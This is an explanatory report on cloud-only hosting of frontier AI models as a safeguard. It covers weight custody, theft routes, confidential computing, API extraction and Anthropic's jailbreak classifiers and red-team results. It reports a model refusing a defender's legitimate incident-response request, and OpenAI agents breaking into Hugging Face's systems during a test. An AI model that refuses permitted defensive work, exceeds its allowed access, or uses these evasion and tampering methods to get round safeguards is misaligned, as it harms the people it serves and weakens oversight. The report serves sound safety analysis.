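# Cloud-only deployment of frontier AI models as a safety control: what it does and does not prevent

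## What cloud-only deployment means and why developers choose it

Cloud-only deployment means running an AI model only on data-centre servers, never on users' own devices. Users send questions or tasks over a network and get back answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all deploy their strongest models this way. Developers often present cloud-only deployment as a safety measure. The most prominent example is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which lists it among the safeguards on military use.

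A model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 or Anthropic's Claude is essentially a file of weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, and anyone who also has enough hardware can run the model. Running a trained model to get answers or actions from it is called inference. Most business customers reach a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model and receive its answers. When a bank's help-desk program passes a customer's question to Claude, the question travels to the server and the answer travels back, while the weights stay on the server.

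However, the word "cloud" does not specify who owns the servers, whose building they are in, who can read the requests, or whether the network is connected to the internet.

### The range of arrangements

Developers and their customers use six main arrangements, which differ in who runs the model's servers (the "operator").

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Who runs the hardware | Cloud-only? |
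|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Servers under the developer's management | The developer | Yes |
| Commercial cloud company's service | The cloud company's data centres | The cloud company | Yes |
| Customer-run cloud | Servers controlled by or for one customer | The customer, or a company on its behalf | Yes |
| Air-gapped installation | Servers on a network with no connection to the public internet | The customer or a contractor | Yes, if users get answers and not the file |
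| Edge device | A machine in the field, such as a drone or phone | Whoever has the machine | No |
| Downloadable weights | Wherever the person downloading chooses | Anyone with the hardware | No |

A user may not notice the difference between a developer's own service and a cloud company's. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells access to Claude in both forms. On Claude Platform on AWS, AWS handles log-in and billing while Anthropic operates the service. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's own service for renting models from many developers, AWS operates the systems that run Claude. Anthropic says that it processes requests and sets usage limits on the Claude Platform, and that AWS does both on Bedrock. Bedrock also offers OpenAI's frontier models, which by December 2026 had been running there for a little under six months, according to OpenAI (2026).

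Some cloud deployments place the servers closer to the user, as in classified government networks. In a commercial example, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced on 2 December 2026 that Claude could run inside customers' own data centres for the first time, in installations called AWS AI Factories. The customer supplies the space and power, while AWS installs and operates the chips, storage and networking. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way. It also reported that each installation keeps a link to AWS's public cloud for management, but that requests and answers stay on the premises unless the customer connects outside services.

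That link means an AI Factory is not air-gapped. In *Claude on-premises*, the German journalist Cornelißen (2026) found no description from AWS or Anthropic of Claude running without an outside connection, and no statement about who holds the weights.

Google goes further and sells its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, a line of equipment for customers' own sites. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes one version that stays connected to Google and another that is fully air-gapped. An air-gapped installation still counts as "cloud-only" if analysts send requests to a data-centre server on the closed network and the developer withholds the model itself from the customer. It does not count if the customer gets the model file, though the two networks could look identical from outside. In June 2026, for example, the software company Palantir began offering US agencies Nvidia's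 open models on isolated networks. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, reported that agencies can train those models on their own data and keep the resulting weights.

A model on an edge device runs on the device itself and does not need a server for each answer. Small models have long run this way, for example in phone camera filters. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and choose the hardware to run it on. They can use a laptop if the model is small enough, rent a server, or install the model in a machine.

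### From staged release to structured access

The present practice grew out of an argument about publishing. Until the late 2010s, AI researchers commonly put their models online, as they did their papers. OpenAI departed from that habit in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that writes text. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) recounts that OpenAI released four sizes of the model over nine months, smallest first, while studying possible harms with outside partners. OpenAI expected the smaller versions to write less convincing fake news, but it could not take back a version once it had been released.

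When OpenAI introduced GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in 2020, it instead kept the weights private and let approved users send requests through a web page and an API. OpenAI sorted possible applications into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords, those it disallowed, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. Anyone building a product on GPT-3 had to meet OpenAI's safety standards.

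In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) turned that example into a general theory. Structured access means a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system, designed to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from getting around the restrictions by altering or rebuilding the system. Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool when combined with suitable hardware. A developer can therefore hand over the file, or keep it and let people use the tool.

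Shevlane argues that handing over information is a poor way to govern a tool with both good and bad uses, because no amount of disclosure enables only the good ones. Users either know too little to run the model or know enough to do anything with it. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text. They withheld that code because the chatbot's replies were often offensive, but users who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot. A developer also cannot take information back after learning that it does harm, and the people who receive it can pass it on.

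Cloud-only deployment avoids these problems and allows two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. They can be built into the model, as when training teaches it to refuse certain requests, or into the procedures around it, as when a developer vets customers. Modification and reproduction controls protect the use controls from removal, since a user who holds the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses.

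Shevlane says developers could also provide structured access without a cloud, by putting a protected copy of the model on the user's machine. They could disguise the model's structure, make it fail if anyone alters its weights, or encrypt it so that it works properly only with a secret key. But Shevlane calls local control an uphill struggle, because the developer has no direct way to monitor use on someone else's computer and a determined attacker has unlimited time with the software. Some products still have to run locally, such as self-driving cars, which cannot count on a good internet connection.

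Hosting a model lets a developer add controls, but the developer still has to add them. A company that hosted a model without vetting users, monitoring use or making any changes would be letting people use the model without giving them the file, as Shevlane describes, but it would not limit what they did with the model. In Shevlane's view, GPT-2's staged release was not structured access, because model size was a crude means of controlling use and nothing prevented users from modifying the versions they downloaded.

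The theory also gives a more precise test of what counts as hosting than the word "cloud" does. Shevlane's essential criterion is that the model sits on hardware the users do not possess. An AI Factory is hard to classify under this test because the servers are in the customer's building but AWS operates them. One party used to hold the building, the machines and the technical means of reading what is on them, but in an AI Factory these are split between the customer and AWS.

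Solaiman, writing at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others to download, replaced the choice between open and closed with a gradient of six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system;
- gradual or staged release, as with GPT-2;
- hosted access, usually a simple page for typing requests and reading answers;
- cloud-based or API access, which lets software use the model and may allow some customisation;
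- downloadable access, where users get the weights but perhaps not the training data;
- fully open, where every component is available.

Both hosted and API access are cloud-only in the sense used here. Solaiman's gradient measures how much of a system outsiders can reach. In Solaiman's account, more openness helps outside researchers and auditors and spreads power more widely, but makes misuse harder to control. The gradient is less informative about who runs the servers. This mattered little in 2023, when hosted models almost always ran on the servers of their developer or a close commercial partner.

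Solaiman also plotted the releases of 2018 to 2022 and found that restriction became more common after GPT-2. Language models with fewer than six billion weights tended to be more open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. This pattern is equally consistent with growing concern about misuse and with the models' growing commercial value.

### The reasons developers give

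The principled reason developers give for cloud-only deployment is to control misuse. In its 2026 statement on its military agreement, OpenAI says that keeping the model in the cloud lets the company run its own safety stack, the set of protections around a deployed model. These include trained refusals, logging, human review and classifiers (separate models that score requests or answers for signs of misuse). OpenAI says this will let it verify for itself that the customer respects the agreed limits. Shevlane attributes OpenAI's 2020 decision to offer GPT-3 through an API partly to commercial factors and partly to worry that people would use an open version to mass-produce disinformation.

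Cloud-only deployment also protects a developer's trade secrets and revenue. A developer that hosts its model can charge for every request, and competitors have no copy to study or resell. Solaiman lists competition, intellectual property and misuse as reasons companies withhold the components others would need to replicate a system. When Amazon announced on-site Claude, it said that AWS had to meet security requirements set by Anthropic, but not why Anthropic set them. According to Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, Amazon also says that a new generation of its security hardware, Nitro v7, was one reason Anthropic allowed Claude onto customers' premises for the first time. Security requirements like these protect both trade secrets and dangerous capabilities, and an outsider cannot tell which the developer had in mind.

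Hardware is a more practical reason. Ordinary personal computers are unlikely to run large and powerful models, as Solaiman observes, so most people could not run a frontier model at home even if they had its weights. Amazon argues that big organisations might otherwise spend years building the necessary infrastructure and have to compete for scarce chips. These limits explain why customers want to rent, but they explain much less about why developers withhold the weights, because a government, a bank or a rival laboratory could find the hardware, and anybody else could rent it by the hour. Developers of open-weight models publish weights that most people cannot run at home, and cloud companies run those models for a fee.

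Hosting also lets a developer improve the model, fix a fault or add a feature for everyone at once. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* promises customers new features the same day they appear in Anthropic's own API, and OpenAI counts the ability to update classifiers among the benefits of its cloud arrangement. The developer can use the same process to make the service safer, by tightening a filter or removing a capability that turned out to be harmful.

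### Whether the safety reason is a commercial reason

An obvious objection is that a developer's choice of cloud-only deployment reveals almost nothing about its motives, because all four reasons recommend the same policy. A company would keep its weights on its own servers whether it cared only about profit or only about preventing harm. Shevlane anticipates part of this objection, granting that people may distrust developers to decide who gets which capabilities when those developers also sell AI services. The chapter answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. It adds that giving everyone the weights would not share out the power to set those rules either, since each user would gain the freedom to use the model but no say in how others use it.

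That reply addresses who should decide, but not why developers choose cloud-only deployment. Motive may not affect how well a control works, but it helps predict whether a developer will keep it. A developer that uses the control mainly to prevent harm should be reluctant to give it up for a sale, while one that uses it mainly to protect income should drop it as soon as a customer pays well and the income is safe without it. Sales to customers who refuse the ordinary cloud are a rough test of motive, because these customers want a model whose developer can't see how they use it, which rules out misuse monitoring.

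Google has sold such a version for more than a year. Shirodkar (2025), who runs Google Distributed Cloud, announced on-site Gemini in April 2025. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described it as the first proprietary frontier model offered for customers' own premises, at a time when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic supported this for their latest models. By August the air-gapped version was generally available while the connected one was still in preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google Cloud promises buyers of its on-site systems total control over their data. In April 2026 the cloud company Cirrascale began selling Gemini from its own data centres, in connected and fully air-gapped forms, with defence among the intended markets, according to TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings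 Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026). *Enterprise AI Goes Air-Gapped via Cloudera Mistral Deal* (Blake, 2026) describes a partnership announced in September 2026 that brings the French developer Mistral's full range of models to the data company Cloudera's platform, with support for air-gapped use.

Anthropic and OpenAI also offer models through AWS's AI Factories, which are not fully air-gapped, and in doing so have given up visibility into how customers use them. Amazon says model providers have no access to customers' content. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the workloads as completely isolated and out of reach of both AWS and Anthropic, though Cornelißen found no independent check of the underlying security claim. Automated classifiers could still run there, but nobody at the developer would read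 the flagged requests. This is most striking for OpenAI, which in February 2026 based its assurances about military use on its own ability to verify what the customer did.

Developers have kept protecting the weights even where they have given up monitoring, as the commercial explanation predicts. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* explains how to protect the weights of the connected version of on-site Gemini while the model is running. The method combines isolated virtual machines, whose contents the surrounding system cannot read, with remote attestation, a procedure by which a machine proves to a distant party what software it is running. Anthropic waited for security that met its requirements. Сизов adds that Anthropic has a further commercial motive, because companies increasingly choose open models that they can run on their own hardware,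 and on-site Claude can compete with those models in places where a closed model could not otherwise be used.

The evidence does not show that safety was a pretext. A developer worried about misuse could also rank the controls in this order. Stolen weights cannot be recovered and could reach anyone, whereas a bank with an unmonitored model is one known customer under contract, and its model still has its trained refusals. Choosing customers carefully may also make up for some of the lost monitoring. Judging by the sales, however, several developers do not think they need to see how a suitable customer uses a frontier model in order to deploy it safely.

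### Four powers and a separate claim

Hosting a model can let its developer keep others from obtaining the weights, see how people use the model, choose who may use it, and change or withdraw it after release. Each of these four powers can fail while the others hold, so "cloud-only" is too broad a description to assess as a single safeguard.

Only the first of these powers failed in the case of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2022, its developer, Stability AI, offered access to a hosted model and planned to release the weights later. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked twelve days after the hosted release. Stability AI could still see and refuse requests on its own servers, but anyone with the leaked file could run the model without them.

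AI Factories divide these powers differently. The developer can no longer see requests and answers. It also loses some control over who uses the model, because each installation serves the customer and the trusted communities the customer selects, such as the agencies of a national government. But the developer largely keeps the power to change the model. Cornelißen points out that AWS and Anthropic decide which models are available in which country, and that the customer has no say if a supplier switches a model off, even if the servers are in its own basement. An air gap weakens that power too, because the installation has no outside connection and the customer can refuse to let an update in.

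OpenAI also claims in its military statement that a cloud deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on an edge device. This claim is separate from the developer's four powers. Its truth depends on physics and engineering, specifically on whether a machine in the field can rely on a distant server, and not on who holds the weights or reads the logs.

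## Keeping the weights out of users' hands

Unlike an API user, a person who holds a model's weights can run the model without the developer logging the requests, keep it indefinitely and pass it on. They can also fine-tune it (train it further) until it stops refusing harmful requests.

Using someone else's weights is far cheaper than training a model from scratch. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and computing power to run the model. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

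A stolen weight file also lacks many of the model's safeguards. Training builds refusals into the weights, but classifiers, logs and human reviewers are separate from them. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 generally, with broader classifiers, and limited Mythos 5 to invited users because of its skill at cyberattacks. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5's capabilities.

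### How durable the built-in safeguards are

A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but fine-tuning removes them easily. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights each. Some imitated a customer who accidentally weakens a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on harmless data, while others were designed to remove the refusals. For each model and attack, the researchers ran 40 trials to find the most damaging settings. They then scored the model's answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how far it complied and how specific and convincing the answers were.

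All 21 models failed against at least one attack, with a worst score above 0.74, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. The researchers counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. That condition matters because clumsy tampering can produce a model that agrees to everything but is too incompetent to help. The study measured whether the models would answer, but not whether the answers would have helped anyone cause harm.

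Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that developers of tamper-resistant models often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers tested the defences, the best held for only several hundred steps.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model looks more promising. An attacker would then have to teach the model the material, rather than just undo its training to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained on filtered data appeared to resist more hostile fine-tuning than earlier work had tested. The comparison covered attempts to extract hazardous biological information from models with at least a billion weights, and the paper calls it rough because the models, data and settings differed between studies. A developer could filter out a narrow area of biology more easily than skill at cyberattacks,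 which overlaps heavily with the ordinary programming ability that customers want.

For the strongest general-purpose models, most safeguards last only while the developer has the sole copy. The AI company Magic acknowledges this in its safety policy, writing that its protections are "generally contingent on the models being securely in our possession". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares this policy with eleven others.

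### How attackers could steal hosted weights

When a developer hosts a model, users never receive the weights, but someone could still steal them. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting unpatched software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others involve bribery, extortion, a compromised supplier or an armed break-in. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against other kinds of targets.

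The variety of attacks makes defence difficult, because strength against one category does not make up for weakness against another. Excellent network security, for example, will not stop an employee who accepts a bribe. RAND therefore defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a whole system should withstand. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
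|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and hobbyist hackers | Access controls and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | Weights stored only on servers; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through restricted software; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing |
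| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, except for copies serving users; eight independent layers of security |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop. Serving customers is part of the difficulty, because a model that answers requests from the internet needs some connection to it, while a research copy can be kept on an isolated network.

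The levels are a synthesis of expert opinion, not a measurement, and the experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some insisted on no more than the low tens.

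### What developers say about their own security

Developers rarely say which RAND security level they meet. Google DeepMind's policy, as METR quotes it, recommends SL2 for models that cross its first thresholds for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that automate it, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt SL4. The policy does not say which of these targets Google has met. Elon Musk's company xAI claims that its security is already sufficient to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models.

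In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it designed its security to protect its strongest models from most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, activists and corporate spies. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". The last category covers anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 includes insider threats, so Anthropic appears to claim somewhat less than SL3.

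The same report lists ten controls. One requires a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights, and another requires staff with privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. A third limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which works because the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. At 10 megabits per second, a two-terabyte file would take more than 18 days to copy out, giving the security team time to notice. The limit does not stop a thief who carries out a storage device or first disables the monitoring.

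An outside estimate is broadly consistent with these statements. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that the most advanced might be starting on some SL4 measures. The speaker stressed that no developer had said this publicly.

According to the security blog's commentary, Anthropic was saying by August 2026 that no frontier developer, including itself, could protect its weights from the sophisticated insiders and state attackers it excludes. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* expects the company to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft but offers no assurance about future attackers. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October, it had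 built a prototype of its main work systems under extreme security and planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon. The prototype mainly tested how much such security would slow staff down, and Anthropic had not given equal attention to physical protection.

### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

No outsider is publicly confirmed to have broken into a frontier developer's servers and taken the weights. RAND counted one leak of a leading model by 2024, or arguably two, involving Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French developer Mistral in 2024. Both leaks began with people who had legitimately received the file. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked its model. Cloud-only deployment is well suited to preventing such leaks.

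The lack of a known break-in is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that the most capable intruders often go undetected for years, and many of the national-security experts it interviewed said most major state operations they knew of had never become public. A government that stole a model would have good reason to use it quietly, and a developer that discovered the theft might also prefer not to announce it.

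### More hosting sites mean more copies

RAND advised developers to keep weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, because a thief needs to steal only the least secure copy. Selling a model through several cloud companies conflicts with that advice. According to Anthropic's risk report, the company offered Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in February 2026. It also had versions of Claude on classified government networks.

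Each new operator brings its own staff, suppliers and buildings. The developer can set security requirements, but it depends on the operator to meet them and to report failures. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as quoted by METR, required the company to document how models on a partner's systems would meet its security standard. This requirement makes the developer examine each site but does not give it control over the partner's employees.

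The number of sites is still growing. According to the security blog, Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent, partly because new computing capacity is being added at providers whose security varies. In October 2026, Anthropic added goals for physical security at data centres as it began building its own. Owning the buildings means relying on one fewer partner, but Anthropic then has to provide the physical security that an experienced cloud company used to provide.

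More copies of the weights do not always mean proportionally more risk. A large cloud company may protect a model better than a small developer could, and RAND notes that even basic use of a modern cloud provider brings a range of protections. The danger comes from sites that are less secure than the rest. For instance, an AWS AI Factory in a customer's building needs protection from the customer's own staff as well as from burglars.

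### Encrypted weights on someone else's hardware

Developers hope to solve that problem with confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is using it. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. On a normal server, an administrator with enough privileges could then read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents the administrator from reading the decrypted weights, and the machine receives the decryption key only after passing remote attestation.

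A developer can take a middle course between hosting a model and handing it over. The customer may hold the servers and an encrypted copy of the weights, as in the local form of structured access that Shevlane describes, but cannot read the weights, fine-tune them freely or run them on another machine. The protection depends on who controls the decryption key. A developer that releases the key over a network can withhold it next time, but at an air-gapped site a local device has to control its release.

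RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was an important next step, though RAND described it as "nascent and not production-ready". It has since entered commercial use, including in Google's on-site Gemini. Amazon's safety policy, as quoted by METR, says the AWS servers Amazon uses for training and inference have built-in confidential-computing properties.

Confidential computing should stop a curious administrator or a customer's employee who wants to copy the file. It is less certain to stop a capable state that has the machine in its own building, because that state has unlimited time and could try side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as electrical signals. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible these attacks are. RAND's SL4 also combines confidential computing with heavy guarding and a ban on unauthorised devices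 nearby. A developer cannot easily enforce the last two in a building that belongs to the suspected attacker.

### Hosted fine-tuning

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights. The customer uploads examples of the behaviour they want, the provider trains a customised copy, and the customer uses that copy through an API. Shevlane considers this an advantage of cloud deployment, because the developer can permit some modifications and forbid others. But fine-tuning still gives users some of the control they would have if they held the weights, since training on even a few harmful examples can suppress a model's refusals.

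Providers first screen customers' uploaded examples for harmful material. According to Hossain and colleagues, earlier studies showed that customers can prepare data that passes this screening but still produces a harmful model. Providers can also add safety examples during training or repair the model afterwards. These two measures depend on the provider controlling the training, so nobody can impose them on a person who downloads the weights.

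Another check is to offer only weaker models for customisation. Anthropic's February 2026 report says that Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most capable model used for its general fine-tuned versions, which include customers' models. Anthropic did not consider Haiku 4.5 capable enough to need its strictest protections, so a customer who removed the model's refusals would gain less than by doing the same to Opus 4.6. The company described use of these fine-tuned versions as limited and had not evaluated whether they behaved as intended.

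A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model still cannot download its weights. The provider can run classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs, and can delete the model if the customer misuses it. Hosted fine-tuning weakens the model's own refusals but leaves these external safeguards in place, if the provider has switched them on.

### Recovering weights through an API

A customer might also try to work out the weights from a model's answers, and Carlini and colleagues partly succeeded in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For under $20 in API charges, they recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, which turns the model's internal calculations into a score for each possible next token. The recovered layers matched the originals up to mathematical rearrangements that don't affect the output. They also found the width of the same layer in the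 larger GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000.

The attack relied on numerical detail that the APIs supplied along with the text. It did not give the researchers a working copy of any model, because the earlier layers, which do most of the processing, stayed hidden. But it showed that an API can reveal something about the weights behind it. After the researchers told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their APIs to make it harder or more expensive, which showed that a provider can defend against such an attack for every user at once.

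RAND lists this kind of extraction among its 38 methods, and its experts agreed they were very uncertain how far attackers could take it. RAND suggests defences such as limiting the number of requests from one account and rewording the model's output. For a customer who wants a model's abilities, distillation is easier, because it trains another model on the answers and doesn't require the original weights.

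### Which attackers custody stops

Withholding the weights works best against ordinary customers, who make up almost all of a model's users. They cannot fine-tune away its refusals beyond what the provider allows, run it unmonitored or give copies to others. Criminals and corporate spies would need to break in, and several developers say they can stop most of them. Outsiders have little means of checking this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, for example, redacts its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Withholding the weights may make theft harder for a capable state that makes a particular model a priority, or for a trusted employee with access, but Anthropic does not claim that it would stop either.

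RAND sorted these attackers by their resources in 2024, when serious hacking still required skilled people. Anthropic now expects AI to improve attackers' abilities faster than defences mature, so a criminal group may become as capable as what RAND then called a state operation. Anthropic also points out that stricter controls on hosted models make theft more attractive, because people who would otherwise misuse the API have more reason to want the weights.

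A developer that keeps control of a model's weights can still cut off unauthorized users after security fails, as an incident in April 2026 illustrates. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key. The key gave them access for about two weeks to models including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Once Anthropic found out, it cut off their access within 90 minutes, which it could not have done if they had taken the weights.

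## Monitoring use and blocking misuse

Laboratories that print DNA for customers can screen each order for sequences that would help someone build a biological weapon. Customers receive the DNA but not the machine that prints it, so every order goes through the laboratory. Shevlane cites this as an older example of the control that hosting gives an AI developer. A company that hosts a model can likewise inspect every request, but it has to do so automatically and at enormous volume.

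### One request, step by step

Suppose a user logs in to a model hosted on the developer's own servers and asks for help making a pathogen more infectious. The developer can check the account's age, country and any earlier warnings, and can apply stricter rules if the account has broken the rules before.

A classifier then scores the request and can block it before it reaches the model. If the request passes, the model may still refuse because of its training. A classifier can also score the answer as the model writes it and cut it off partway. Anthropic says its classifiers evaluate Claude's responses either before or after delivery, so some checks stop an answer and others only report it.

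The developer logs exchanges with the model and can review them later. Anthropic uses two tools to review large numbers of conversations. Clio groups similar conversations, and hierarchical summarisation condenses each conversation and then condenses the summaries. These tools let an investigator spot a pattern spread over hundreds of conversations without reading them all.

If the pattern suggests misuse, investigators try to work out who is behind it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company then bans the accounts and uses the findings to strengthen its defences. The developer may also alert the authorities, other companies and the victims. Google says it protects Gemini in a similar way, with classifiers, safeguards inside the model and the disabling of malicious accounts.

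Once a user has the weights, the model's own refusal is the only one of these steps that remains, and fine-tuning can remove it. The developer can supply classifiers along with the weights, but the user decides whether to run them. The developer might still hear about misuse from the police or the press, but it would have no log to review or account to ban.

### How well classifiers work

The best-documented classifiers are Anthropic's, which the company built to stop universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, and a universal one works on most harmful questions in a subject. Someone could use a single universal jailbreak to get help with every stage of a dangerous project.

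Anthropic described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a written description of harmful and permissible content. Anthropic used it to generate artificial examples of both, then used the examples to train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. When a new threat appears, the company can change the description and generate new training examples.

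This version added 23% to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, say the extra computing and refusals limited its practical use. In further testing, they found that some harmful exchanges looked innocent to a classifier that saw only the request or only the answer. The Anthropic researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer in light of the request.

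To reduce computation, they put a check that needs little compute in front of the one that needs more. In the final version, this first check is a linear probe. A model calculates thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. It averages this score over recent tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it.

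The probe costs almost nothing because the model has already calculated the activations. In the researchers' worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate model. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores:

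final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A probe needs access to the model's activations, so whoever runs the model can use one, but an outside company that sees only requests and answers cannot.

The researchers tested four designs by offering people rewards for breaking them. Participants looked for a single method that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. The researchers called an attack "high-risk" if it succeeded on more than five questions.

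| Design | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are large and clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because so few attacks succeeded. At the rebuilt 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk attacks on average. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none.

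Nobody found a method that got all eight questions answered under the final design, in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying. Participants in the reward programme had also failed to find one for the earlier design with two separate classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues note that expert testers outside the programme succeeded, with substantial effort and automated tools. A determined and well-equipped attacker may therefore do better than the published totals suggest.

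Independent tests could settle some of this doubt. Two government bodies that test AI models, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, attacked versions of Anthropic's system. Cunningham and colleagues thank them but give none of their results, so the published figures for attacks, refusals and cost all come from Anthropic, which sells the model.

Evading a classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker. The researchers tried two evasion methods on Claude Opus 4 and measured its accuracy on difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one method and to 49% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that attackers could develop methods that reduce accuracy less.

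### The cost of wrongful refusals

In a month-long trial, the final design scored live requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and flagged 0.05% of them. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, but most were probably innocent, because people rarely ask for help with weapons of mass destruction.

Refusals average one in 2,000, but some users meet far more of them than others. A virologist who asks about pathogens every day is more likely to be refused than someone planning a holiday, who may never see a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

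Security staff have a similar problem, because investigating an attack involves much of the same material as carrying one out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. According to Cisco's threat-research arm, Talos, Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. Switching to an open-weight model delayed Hugging Face's response, and few other victims would have had the expertise to switch so quickly.

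Cisco Talos argues that organisations should control the safeguards on the models they use for defence, and suggests that they measure how often their models refuse. This argument is strongest for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders can make the same request. It is weaker for biological weapons, because far fewer people legitimately need the most dangerous information. Anthropic's test results cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a classifier for cyberattacks would probably refuse more legitimate requests or miss more attacks.

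### Why rare misuse is hard to find

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. In an example with invented numbers, a provider receives a billion requests a day, 100 of them harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A second check of the flagged requests keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

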